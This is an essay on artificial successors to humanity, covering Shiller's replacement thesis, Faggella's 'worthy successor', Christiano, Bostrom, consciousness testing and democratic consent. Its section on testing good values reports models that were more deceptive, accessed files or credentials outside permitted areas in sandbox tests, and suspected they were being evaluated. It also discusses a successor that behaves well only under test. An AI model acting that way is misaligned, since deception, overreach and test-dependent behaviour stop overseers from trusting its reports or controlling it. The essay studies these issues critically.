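Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for love. It also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

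Shiller's main moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle. It holds that when a fairly small sacrifice by us would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who will be alive then. The last clause matters because a policy can change who is born. If a government decides to burn more coal, people take different jobs, meet different partners and have different children. Two centuries later, a woman in a flooded city can't complain that a cleaner policy would have been better for her, because under that policy she would never have been born. Most of us still think that burning the coal was wrong. Shiller infers that it can be wrong to produce a worse-off population even when this makes no particular person worse off, and argues that we have a similar reason to produce a better-off one.

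We ordinarily distinguish harming people from failing to help them. You may not steal your neighbour's car, for example, but you don't have to buy him one. Shiller replies that this distinction doesn't apply when our choices determine who will exist, because we are then choosing between populations rather than harming or helping particular people. He also points out that almost every large policy will do some harm in the far future, so if benefits couldn't make up for harms, we could justify hardly any of them. This is a good argument for giving benefits some weight, but it doesn't show that they must count as much as harms.

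Since resources are finite, the land and energy that keep humans alive could instead support beings with better lives. Shiller's Artificial Replacement Thesis is that once we can design such beings, and they use resources more efficiently than we do, we should engineer our own extinction and give them our resources. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, partly because wild animals suffer so much. Dietrich wants humans to leave so that other species can live in peace, but Shiller's reasoning might justify eliminating those species too.

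Shiller rules out force and suicide. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. If every generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to disappear. Shiller leaves open whether we have a strict obligation to do this, saying only that it would be "the good and decent thing". He doesn't want to stop anyone from having children.

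These limits make the proposal much less alarming but also hard to carry out. Voluntary extinction requires everyone to agree, and most people would have to give up something they want very much. If one village of 1,000 people refused and doubled its population every 50 years, it would have more than eight billion inhabitants after 1,150 years.

### Imperfection, enhancement and diversity

Shiller partly agrees with people who think that imperfections make human lives better, because a life in which we always got what we wanted might be happy but meaningless. But he doubts that we happen to have exactly the right amount of misery. We don't teach children to be bad with money so that they will enjoy financial stability more. If some imperfections do improve a life, engineers could include them, and Shiller mentions gambling problems and romantic failure as possibilities. But an engineer who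 gave a conscious being a gambling problem would bear serious responsibility for the harm, even if the aim was to make its life more meaningful.

Another objection is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to start afresh, because nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair. Even perfected humans would need food and a great deal of farmland. That is fair for biological humans, but uploaded people wouldn't need farms. If people can survive being uploaded, they could have most of the machines' advantages, and the case for replacing them would be much weaker.

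The last objection Shiller considers is that humans, like pandas, deserve to survive for the sake of diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that humans have destroyed a lot of natural diversity. He also thinks it may be unfair to give people worse lives to make the world more varied. Finally, he suggests that we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities. He presents this as consistent with the spirit of his proposal, although it would mean that humans don't go extinct.

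He allows readers to treat the argument as a reductio and reject at least one premise because together they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. They could deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have done so. He considers this reasonable but precarious, since better science might prove them wrong. They could also say that our value is hard to replace, or that we owe little to future generations. Readers could even accept all his premises and still avoid the conclusion, because his arithmetic is compatible with keeping some people.

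### Ten billion people or a hundred billion machines

Suppose the Earth's resources can support either 10 billion humans, each with a welfare of 50, or 100 billion machines, each with a welfare of 80. The numbers are invented, but they fit Shiller's assumption that each machine could have a better life than a human and use fewer resources.

| Share of resources | Humans | Machines | Total welfare | Average welfare |
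|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to humans | 10 billion | None | 500 billion | 50 |
| 10% to humans | 1 billion | 90 billion | 7,250 billion | 79.67 |
| 1% to humans | 100 million | 99 billion | 7,925 billion | 79.97 |
| All to machines | None | 100 billion | 8,000 billion | 80 |

Full replacement makes the total 16 times as large, but nearly all the gain comes from building machines. Getting rid of the last 100 million people adds only 75 billion, which is less than 1 per cent. Keeping a billion people would reduce the total by about 9 per cent. Someone who wants the largest total therefore has a strong reason to give machines most of the resources and a very weak reason to make humanity extinct. Almost any other consideration could outweigh the reason for extinction, including people's preference not to die out.

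The machines might also feel nothing, and their welfare would then be zero. If we weight each outcome by its probability, full replacement still has the higher expected total whenever the chance that they feel is above 6.25 per cent (500 ÷ 8,000). At 10 per cent, the expected total is 800 billion, against 500 billion for the humans. Yet there would be a 90 per cent chance that we had replaced every person with machines that experience nothing. Giving 1 per cent of the resources to humans would lower the expected total only from 800 to 797 billion, and would guarantee that somebody was left to enjoy the world. A strict maximiser would refuse even that, but most of us would accept the loss, especially since the survivors might later find out whether the machines felt anything and could change course.

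Judging outcomes by average welfare would not fully avoid these results. If we are sure that the machines feel, an average view still supports replacing everyone, because the machines have the higher average. It is more cautious when we are unsure. If we count the average in a world without feeling as zero, full replacement wins only when the chance that machines feel is above 62.5 per cent (50 ÷ 80). Averaging also has absurd implications of its own, since it ranks a single machine with a welfare of 81 above 100 billion machines with 80 each.

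On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Machines that we never build lose nothing, so we have no duty to build them for their own sake. But on this view there is also nothing wrong with extinction if everyone freely decides not to have children and nobody minds. The simplest version of the view also can't easily explain what is wrong in the case of the flooded city, because the woman who lives there isn't worse off than she would otherwise have been.

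These results count against using total welfare as our only guide, and so does the fact that the 100 billion happy machines would then have to be replaced too. More than eight trillion barely contented machines, each with a welfare of 1, would have a larger total. Numbers can still matter. A lifeboat crew that can reach either five people or fifty should normally go to the fifty. But the crew is helping people who are already in the water, and nobody would ask it to let five people drown because their food could support fifty new people.

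### Dying out and having died out

Émile Torres, a co-author of "The TESCREAL Bundle", distinguishes the process of going extinct, which is like dying, from the state of being extinct, which is like being dead. Shiller tries to make the process painless, so his critics mostly have to object to the resulting state.

Torres sorts views about extinction into three families. On equivalence views, only the process of going extinct can be bad. If a superintelligence killed everyone in a week, that would be terrible because of the suffering and the shortened lives, but there would be nothing further to regret about a world without humans. Torres mostly agrees. On further-loss views, we should also regret all the happiness, science and art that humans would have produced. Parfit, who held such a view, thought the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing everyone was much greater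 than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent. Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, for example because it would end human suffering, though most oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

An equivalence theorist would not object to Shiller's proposal if everyone truly agreed to it, but would see no duty to carry it out. Further-loss theorists would have to ask whether the machines supply what humans would have supplied. A utilitarian who cares only about total happiness would call human extinction a disaster if it left nobody behind, but a triumph if happier machines took over. This utilitarian could move from the further-loss view to pro-extinctionism without changing values, just because somebody had built the machines. Someone who values human friendships and songs in particular would still object. Pro-extinctionists who want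 to end suffering might not welcome 100 billion new minds, unless those minds could never suffer.

In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, a reply to Torres, Vilaça (2026) complains that Torres reviews little of the literature and never explains why these three families are the main ones. Vilaça bases the first complaint partly on a Google Scholar search for "artificial superintelligence" and "theoretical framework" that returned 259 results, but admits that they may not all be relevant, so the search doesn't show that anyone had already answered Torres's question. The second complaint is fair, and replacement shows that the boundaries between the families can depend on what comes after us.

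Vilaça also warns that superintelligence is a dramatic threat that may distract people from more likely ones. The warning is sensible, but it is a weak objection to Torres, who also doubts that superintelligence will kill everyone and uses the scenario to find out what people think would be bad about it.

### Keeping what we already have

Shiller finds it hard to see what is valuable about humans that machines couldn't replace. But perhaps we should sometimes keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something better. Cohen (2011) defends a bias of this kind in *Rescuing conservatism*. He was a socialist, and his conservatism had little to do with conservative political parties.

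Cohen's example is a fine statue that someone happily destroys to make a slightly better one. He says this person treats the statue as if it had only ever been a "vessel of aesthetic value", when it deserved to be valued as the particular thing it was. *Finding Oneself in the Other* (Bader, 2013), a review of the book that contains the essay, lists two further reasons Cohen gives for keeping things. We may have a personal relationship with them, and we should accept some parts of the world as given instead of treating everything as material to reshape.

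Everyone now alive would die naturally under Shiller's plan, so Cohen's argument counts against it only if humanity itself, with its families, languages and long-running disputes, is a valuable thing. This seems plausible, but Cohen's bias in favor of existing valuable things isn't absolute, so its strength also matters. Suppose a statue has a value of 100 and we give it a bonus of 20 because it already exists. We should then keep it over a replacement worth 115, but not over one worth 125.

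In the earlier example, giving everything to machines raises the total by 7,500 billion, which is 15 times humanity's present welfare. No modest bonus could justify keeping the whole Earth for humans. But keeping 100 million people reduces that gain by only 75 billion, or 15 per cent of humanity's present welfare, and a modest bonus might outweigh that loss. Cohen's argument therefore supports humanity's survival much more strongly than it supports letting humanity keep everything it has.

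Bader points out that the replacement, once it exists, seems to deserve this sort of bonus too, so people could have good reason to dread it beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. He thinks it would be more promising to say that existing things have a status we should respect than that they have extra value. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that people who judge actions by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. On this approach, humanity's long history would count in its favor, but enough happy machines could still outweigh it.

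*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) offers another explanation, which avoids the bonus. Nebel thinks we should care about some things for their own sake, and that we have reason to preserve them when this is good for them. For example, ending a friendship is bad for the friendship, and bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem. But he thinks it can't be better for someone to come into existence than never to exist. If so, we don't owe it to unbuilt machines to build them, but we may owe it to humanity to let it continue. This fits many people's intuitions, though it is unclear whether a whole species has a good of its own.

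Nebel also allows that some things have a proper end. A pavement drawing may be better because it fades, and a conversation can go on too long. A successionist might say the same of humanity. But a conversation usually reaches its proper end when people have said what they wanted to say, and there is little sign that humanity has reached that point.

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Samuel Scheffler argues that some of our strongest reasons for wanting humans to continue come from our existing attachments rather than from a duty to promote the good, since valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. He groups these reasons under love, interest, valuation and reciprocity.

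The reasons of interest are the hardest for Shiller to answer. In earlier lectures, Scheffler asked people to imagine that everyone else will die thirty days after they do. Their own lives would be no shorter, but much of what they do might come to seem pointless. Shiller's principle applies only if replacement requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, and he says that the last humans could have their artificial progeny for company.

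That would help some people more than others. A mathematician might be delighted that machines would continue her work. A cancer researcher might be less consoled, because machines wouldn't need a cure. A man who hopes his great-grandchildren will sing the songs his grandmother taught him would lose nearly everything he was hoping for. Replacement would be a great loss for most people now alive, even if it were painless. Shiller could reply that this loss is small compared with the happiness of 100 billion machines in every later generation. But he would then be relying on the size of the total, which his principle was supposed to leave open.

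Scheffler's argument may not always count against replacing humanity, because attachments can change. People who had grown up with machines and loved them might mind replacement less. They would at least know the beings they were deciding about, which Shiller's readers can't.

### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) make a much weaker proposal in *Human Extinction and AI*. They think human extinction would be a great loss that we should try to prevent. But they think that if runaway climate change or an incurable virus were about to kill everyone, leaving artificial successors would be better than leaving nothing.

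Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn to imitate her seriously ill daughter, so that it can take the girl's place if she dies. In the same way, a robot could watch a person for years and copy her voice, tastes and affections. They expect such robots probably wouldn't be conscious as we are, but think the robots would preserve part of our value by keeping our knowledge and behaving well. The robots might also later restart life from chemicals, and conscious beings might eventually evolve again.

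It is hard to imagine a disaster that leaves people enough time and industrial capacity to build a population of robots but not to keep a few thousand humans alive in sealed shelters. Lavazza and Vilaça recognise that their plan needs a slow disaster, or preparation long before a sudden one. They argue that even a superintelligent AI might not find a cure or reverse climate change in time. That is possible, but preventing extinction wouldn't require saving everyone or repairing the climate.

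There would probably be too few robots to copy everybody, so Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to exclude criminals and whether to favour artists for their rich inner lives. They doubt that voters could settle such questions, and suggest training an algorithm to choose the successors' traits, perhaps after a democratic vote to rely on it. But somebody would still have to decide which traits the algorithm should treat as good, and people who disagreed about the successors would presumably disagree about that too.

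Torres calls the idea "digital eugenics". Vilaça rejects the label because Torres elsewhere uses it for people who want to do away with biology, whereas the 2024 paper treats successors as only a last resort. Vilaça is right that the paper doesn't propose replacing anyone who could otherwise live. Still, a procedure for choosing which people and traits deserve to continue raises some of the same worries as eugenics, even if extinction is inevitable.

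In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Alexandre Erler worries that the proposal accepts extinction too quickly, and that the money and effort might do more good if used to prevent the disaster. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that a network of successors might stop a rogue superintelligence from interfering with their plan. Erler replies that friendly AI strong enough to do that would presumably be able to save us too. But he grants that having no plan for the worst case could be irresponsible.

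Whether to spend money on preventing extinction or on preparing successors depends on how much of our value the successors would preserve. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and a government can afford either to reduce it to 9 per cent or to prepare successors. Prevention would save 1 per cent of humanity's value on average. Successors who preserved a fifth of that value would save 2 per cent (10 per cent of 20 per cent), so the government should prepare them. If they felt nothing and preserved only a twentieth, they would save half of 1 per cent, and the government should spend the money on prevention.

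## What would make a successor worthy

Few people who would welcome artificial successors want just any machine to take over, and some have tried to say which ones would deserve to. The phrase "worthy successor" comes from Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research and publishing firm Emerj and hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity.

### Faggella's torch and flame

Faggella wants advanced AI to produce a worthy successor, by which he means a mind with such great abilities and such good judgement that you would "gladly prefer" to let it decide, in humanity's place, how life develops from then on. The Center for Genetics and Society reprints this definition from Wired's report on a symposium he held. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes another version, in which a worthy successor has more capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently)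 moral value" than all of humanity.

The word "subsequently" is odd, because it suggests that a being acquires moral value by being capable, clever and hard to kill. Bostrom's paperclip maker is all of those things, but Faggella rules it out in his essays and talks by requiring two more traits. The successor must be conscious, and it must be "autopoietic", a word biologists coined for the way a living cell keeps making itself. Faggella uses it for a mind that keeps developing new powers and discovering new kinds of value. An economy of brilliant machines that felt nothing would fail his test, and so would a conscious machine that only ever wanted paperclips. He is therefore much more selective than people who would accept whatever machine prevailed. In January 2026 he also discussed "succession scenarios to avoid" with the journalist Robert Wright in *AI After Us*.

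According to Vox, Faggella compares consciousness, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, to a flame, and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and experience bliss we can't imagine, he asks, shouldn't we let it?

Perhaps we should pass the torch of consciousness to machines, but one torch can light another without going out. The comparison gives a reason to make conscious machines, but it doesn't explain why people would have to disappear afterwards. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* illustrates the difference with an engineered forest where the trees grow handholds for climbing, the wolves never attack people and there are no mosquitoes. Its author would love such a forest to exist, but wouldn't want it to replace all the others.

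Faggella's definition also depends on what "you" would gladly prefer, and people prefer very different things. A lonely man might gladly hand the future to a chatbot that flatters him. To be useful, the test has to be about what people would prefer if they understood the machine and it hadn't manipulated them, which is much harder to establish.

It is also unclear how anyone could use the test. On the podcast Sutner co-hosts, Faggella said that humanity would probably "fade out" not long after human-level AI arrived, and that he doubts we will have much control over this. A standard for successors matters only if somebody can turn down a machine that doesn't meet it. Faggella does treat the choice of method as a separate question. The podcast London Futurists describes his three-by-three matrix, which sorts opinions by the futures people want and the methods they would accept. Someone can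 therefore want machines to take over eventually and still want strict controls on how that happens.

### The symposium in New York

Faggella held another symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Vox reporter Sigal Samuel attended on condition that she named only the keynote speakers. She met staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as people from think tanks that directly influence the US government's AI policy.

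One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, rejected the whole idea and wanted AI to remain a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella called him brave and told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. In his own talk, Faggella said it would be a mistake to tie our moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes" (humans have 23 pairs), and the audience applauded loudly.

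Those who disagreed with Carson also disagreed with one another. A biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans, and that people should then "take it off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and ours. In the biologist's view, only a select group of people would make the transition. The AI company researcher thought the human spirit would live on in machines trained on our writing, even if no one made the transition.

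Neither man seems to have applied Faggella's test. If people give up control of AI, they can no longer insist that it stay conscious or keep creating anything of value. Every language model learns from human text, so the researcher's consolation would apply equally to a model that felt nothing. Samuel describes only a few conversations, and other guests may have been more careful. But it is a little worrying that people at a symposium on worthy successors were so relaxed about whether a successor would be worthy.

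### Christiano, Carlsmith and Bostrom

Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, proposed a more exact test in 2018 for unaligned AIs, meaning ones that aren't trying to do what people want. He would call such an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI 100, a good successor has to be worth more than 90. Christiano was mostly asking what the AI would do with the rest of the universe, so a machine could pass his test and still treat people on Earth badly.

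Christiano thinks compassionate people are likely to confuse whether an AI's welfare matters with whether we should be happy with what it would do if it had power. A prisoner has a right not to be tortured, but that doesn't make him a good choice for president. He worries that companies will build AIs to seem sympathetic, and that anyone who doubts them will look like a monster. People who expect AI to be like our children imagine it spreading through space and making strange art, but Christiano thinks an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit is just as realistic.

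Christiano still thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his example, engineers could simulate evolution until it produced a civilisation, then test whether that civilisation would hand its own world to decent strangers if the alternative was a serious risk of extinction. If it would, the engineers would give it our world. If every decent civilisation did the same, each would lose one world and gain another, and the selfish ones would be left out. He admits that the plan is insane and hopelessly impractical. But it suggests that a successor needn't share our exact values to be acceptable, although a fair exchange might not comfort the people who lost their own world.

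*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that people rate unaligned AIs too low because they picture paperclip makers. An AI that learned from human writing might have fairly familiar values even if it didn't obey anyone. Christiano guessed that good unaligned successors could recover about a quarter of the value we would lose by failing at alignment, though he thought the true figure could be zero or over 90 per cent. He would still rather build an aligned AI, because people could then keep thinking about what they wanted before doing anything permanent.

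Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, asks in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* how beings with different values should treat one another and share power. Many people fear that a very powerful AI whose values were slightly wrong would remake the universe into something we would hate. Carlsmith points out that the same fear applies to other humans. Two neighbours may get on well and agree about nearly everything, but if both had unlimited power and a thousand years to refine their ideas, each might want a universe that horrified the other.

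The economist Robin Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of treating the machines as hostile outsiders and of wanting too much control over the values of the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this implausible but thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort. He responds by taking seriously the ordinary virtues that let people with different values live together, such as tolerance and respect for boundaries. But he doesn't think gentleness alone is enough. He discusses Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears in Alaska for thirteen summers because he loved them, until one killed and ate him.

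Carlsmith's own candidate for a successor is quite modest. According to The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*, the show notes for his 2025 interview with Faggella, he has in mind a wiser civilisation that uses AI to think more clearly and do better philosophy. Humans could still be running it, in which case there would have been no succession. Other guests on The Trajectory set different standards. Hanson's episode is titled "A Successor Must be Adaptive", but adaptiveness alone is a low standard, since even a rabies virus could meet it.

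In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) looks for a standard beyond Earth. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", the being or beings whose preferences dominate the cosmos. They might be very advanced alien civilisations, the people running a simulation we live in, or a god. If they have shared norms, Bostrom thinks we have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects them. Similarly, if everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it.

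A good cosmic citizen would be modest, cooperative and fairly easy to satisfy. Bostrom thinks human values do well in this respect, because we would much prefer a guaranteed galaxy to a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. He also warns against deciding for ourselves how much our interests should count. The cosmic rule might be one vote per civilisation or one vote per unit of energy.

But nobody has heard from the cosmic host. *What can we say about the cosmic host* raises the question of whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable, and argues that it relies on poorly supported assumptions about how aliens and superintelligences would think. Bostrom accepts that, without a message from the host, we may have only our own moral thinking to go on. He suggests we can still ask how things look to somebody with a different history, which is good advice even for people who don't believe in a host. It would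 also be unwise to defer completely to beings because they are powerful. We should respect a host's norms, but not help it wrong others.

These standards can lead to opposite judgments of the same machine. A machine that is ecstatically happy, keeps inventing new arts and takes whatever its neighbours can't defend seems to meet Faggella's criteria, but Bostrom would call it a terrible citizen. One that keeps its promises, takes little and looks after living things, but feels nothing, would fail Faggella's test. It might pass Bostrom's, since he doesn't require consciousness.

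### Testing for consciousness

Even if people agreed on Faggella's standard, they would still have to find out whether a machine was conscious, and asking it wouldn't help much. Language models learn from billions of sentences by people describing their experiences, so they can describe experiences convincingly whether or not they have any. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem. A behavioural sign of pain in an octopus is useful evidence because octopuses don't learn from human writing what people find persuasive.

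Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed examining how the system works instead, most recently in a 2025 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They take the leading scientific theories of consciousness, work out what each one requires, and look for those features in the machine. On global workspace theory, for example, many specialised processes compete to put information into a small shared space, which then broadcasts it to all of them. Engineers can check whether an AI has a similar structure. In 2023 the group found that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that would be. The method assumes that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. If living tissue is also necessary, a machine could have every feature they look for without being conscious.

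Researchers also test whether a model's reports about itself are accurate. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activity inside a model that went with a particular concept, added that pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it hardly ever reported a thought when Lindsey hadn't added one. The model can't have copied these answers from human writing, because no text could have told it which concept he had picked. The results are evidence that the model has a limited and unreliable ability to monitor its own states, but not yet that it has experiences, since a thermostat monitors itself too.

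The same month, Cameron Berg and colleagues reported finding internal features of a model that were associated with deception and role-play. In response to certain prompts, the model nearly always claimed to have experiences when they suppressed these features, and seldom did when they strengthened them. Nearly all the honest speakers in the model's training data were conscious humans, so pushing it towards honesty might simply make it talk more like them. The result therefore doesn't show that the model is conscious and usually hides it.

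Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public about AI with "subjective experience". The median researcher gave a 25 per cent chance that such a system would exist by 2034 and a 70 per cent chance by 2100. The public's medians for the same dates were 30 and 60 per cent. If the researchers are roughly right, people could have machines capable of replacing them long before anyone can say confidently whether those machines have subjective experience.

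Consciousness would not make a machine more important than we are. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether any being could deserve priority over us as we do over frogs. One way would be to have far more of whatever gives us our moral standing, such as the capacity for pleasure. Someone would then have to measure that capacity, which is harder than detecting consciousness.

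### Testing for good values

Developers know somewhat more about how their models behave. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026). Reuters was relaying the Wall Street Journal, which also reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. It is encouraging that the tests caught a problem and the company acted before release. The case also showed that a leading developer can try to build a well-behaved model and get a worse one.

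A model that passes a safety test is harder to interpret than one that fails. In November Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When testers weakened the barriers around the model, it used files or login credentials outside its permitted area in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. But it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tested a pre-release version, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment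 evaluation.

A machine's suspicion that it is being tested matters because test results are good evidence only if the machine behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Suppose a machine would do something terrible in one decision out of every 1,000. If it behaved the same way in tests, its chance of getting through 3,000 independent tests without a failure would be only about 5 per cent (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so a clean record would be good evidence that its failure rate is lower than one in 1,000. But if it behaves well only when it suspects a test, even three million clean results would show very little.

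A machine might behave well indefinitely if it could never be sure the tests were over. Christiano's simulated civilisations would have this reason to be nice, though he wasn't sure that testers could catch one that was only pretending. The handover would probably remove the doubt for a real successor. Once it controlled the power stations and the army, it would have little reason to care whether anyone was still testing it. Testers therefore most need to know how a machine would behave with that much control, but they can't safely give it that control to find out.

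Testing may also wrong the machine. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AIs whose interests matter, it will be extremely hard to keep ourselves safe without mistreating them. Researchers who deceive a model about its situation and alter its personality until they like the results are treating it in ways that would be outrageous if done to a person. This objection becomes stronger the better a candidate meets Faggella's standard.

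### What people have said they want

Surveys show little enthusiasm for the kind of machine Faggella describes, which would have to be both sentient and smarter than humans. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, surveyed 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 63 per cent supported banning AI that is smarter than humans and 69 per cent supported banning sentient AI. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so its choice of questions should be treated with some caution.

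AI researchers have mostly addressed how likely AI is to displace humanity, rather than what would make a successor worthy. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them how likely future AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer to one version of the question was 5 per cent. These answers are forecasts, so a successionist who looked forward to the event could give the same figure as someone who dreaded it.

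None of these surveys asked whether people would accept a conscious, kind and wise successor, and the answer might depend on how the question described it. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's view that the loss of the last survivors would be far worse than the deaths of most of humanity. Fewer than a quarter of participants agreed when the researchers described only the catastrophes. About three quarters agreed when told that, if humanity survived, its future would be better than today in every conceivable way. A pollster could probably move opinion on successors too by describing a wonderful machine civilisation. But approval of that description wouldn't amount to consent, because the actual machines might not match it.

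### Who may decide

In practice, very few people are in a position to choose a successor. Qureshi summarises an interview with a writer who studies the AI industry as an anthropologist would. The writer says that few people have the skills to build the most advanced systems, so their personal beliefs strongly influence decisions that could affect all of civilisation. The writer also finds it troubling that prominent figures can't even agree that humans should stay in control. Samuel adds in Vox that several of successionism's wealthy backers want to escape democratic governments by founding colonies in space or self-governing cities on Earth.

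Faggella expects the public to demand a say. London Futurists describes his idea of a "political singularity", the moment when people realise that the most important question is whether to create an AI with godlike powers, and on what conditions. An international vote would be better than leaving the decision to a few companies. But if 60 per cent of the world's eight billion people voted to hand over power, more than three billion would have refused or been too young to vote.

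Democracies often have to override minorities, for example to build a railway. This is acceptable partly because the losers keep their rights and can win the next election. A permanent transfer of power would remove that chance. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to set new goals when the old ones turn out badly. A generation that handed over power would use this ability once and deprive its grandchildren of it, and if humanity ceased to exist, it could no longer set any goals.

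Successionists can reply that nobody consented to the present arrangement either. No child agrees to be born into a world with nuclear weapons, and future people can't vote on anything we do. That is true, so requiring everyone to agree to every risk would forbid almost everything. But the more a decision would prevent later people from trying to repair it, the more agreement it ought to need.

A compromise might need less agreement, because it would take less from those who refuse. In June 2026 Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published a case for eventually handing decisions to AIs that are aligned, well tested and morally reflective. It suggests a deal for people who fear that such AIs would create something good but alien: present human values would govern our region of space, and AIs would use distant regions to produce as much value as possible.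 People could then keep Earth without stopping others from using distant galaxies. However, the AIs would be far stronger than the humans, who would need an excellent reason to trust them to keep the deal, beyond good test results from before the handover.

### Waiting and its costs

It is usually worth giving something up to delay a step that can't be undone if you will learn something in the meantime. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a machine would be a worthy successor, and that a future with a worthy successor is worth 100, one with an unworthy successor 0, and one in which humans stay in charge 40. Handing over power now is worth 60 on average. If people could wait until they knew what the machine was like, they could hand over power only if it was worthy, which is worth 76 on average (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40). A successionist who accepts these figures should want to wait, even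 if waiting carries up to about a 21 per cent chance of losing everything.

The advantage of waiting disappears if people learn nothing in the meantime. A successionist who thinks science will never settle whether machines are conscious has less reason to wait, but would be staking humanity on an unsettled question.

If the resources a successor could use will last for ten billion years, a century's delay wastes about one part in 100 million of them. Bostrom agrees that such a delay matters little on an astronomical timescale, but he is more concerned that it could become permanent. If one developer is a year ahead of its rivals and pauses for six months to check its safety measures, the pause will end because the rivals will catch up. If campaigners persuade world leaders to stop all advanced AI for six months, opinion may harden and the new regulators may look for reasons to continue. During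 the halt, someone could release an engineered disease, or a government could use fairly simple AI to censor dissent so thoroughly that the halt never ended.

This is successionists' best argument against delay, and it would persuade many transhumanists too. But it applies mainly to delays without a clear end or purpose. A pause that ends once researchers can pass certain tests is less likely to last forever, provided that passing them is possible. The same technologies could also cause a catastrophe while companies race, and Bostrom acknowledges that racing might lead to conflicts that destroy the world.

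Delay would also mean more deaths. About 60 million people die every year, and a superintelligence might cure much of what kills them. (Bostrom puts this at 1.4 per cent of the people now alive, but it is closer to 0.75 per cent.) Someone who is 85 could reasonably resent being told that humanity has plenty of time. But curing diseases doesn't require anyone to give the machine control of the government or the planet. The 85-year-old needs very good medical care, and would gain nothing from a successor that let humanity fade out.

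If the machine is conscious, it would have to wait as well, perhaps in conditions it hated. Its keepers would owe it decent treatment in the meantime, which might include letting it refuse some experiments or end a distressing conversation, but they wouldn't owe it control of the world.

The case for building a successor is much stronger if humanity is almost certain to die out anyway. Nina Panickssery, who rejects replacement even by better beings, grants in *Why I am not a successionist* that it would then be worth trying to build a worthy successor. People would have little to lose by acting before they were sure it was worthy. But AI companies would be badly placed to tell everyone else that extinction was almost certain, particularly if their own machines were the cause.
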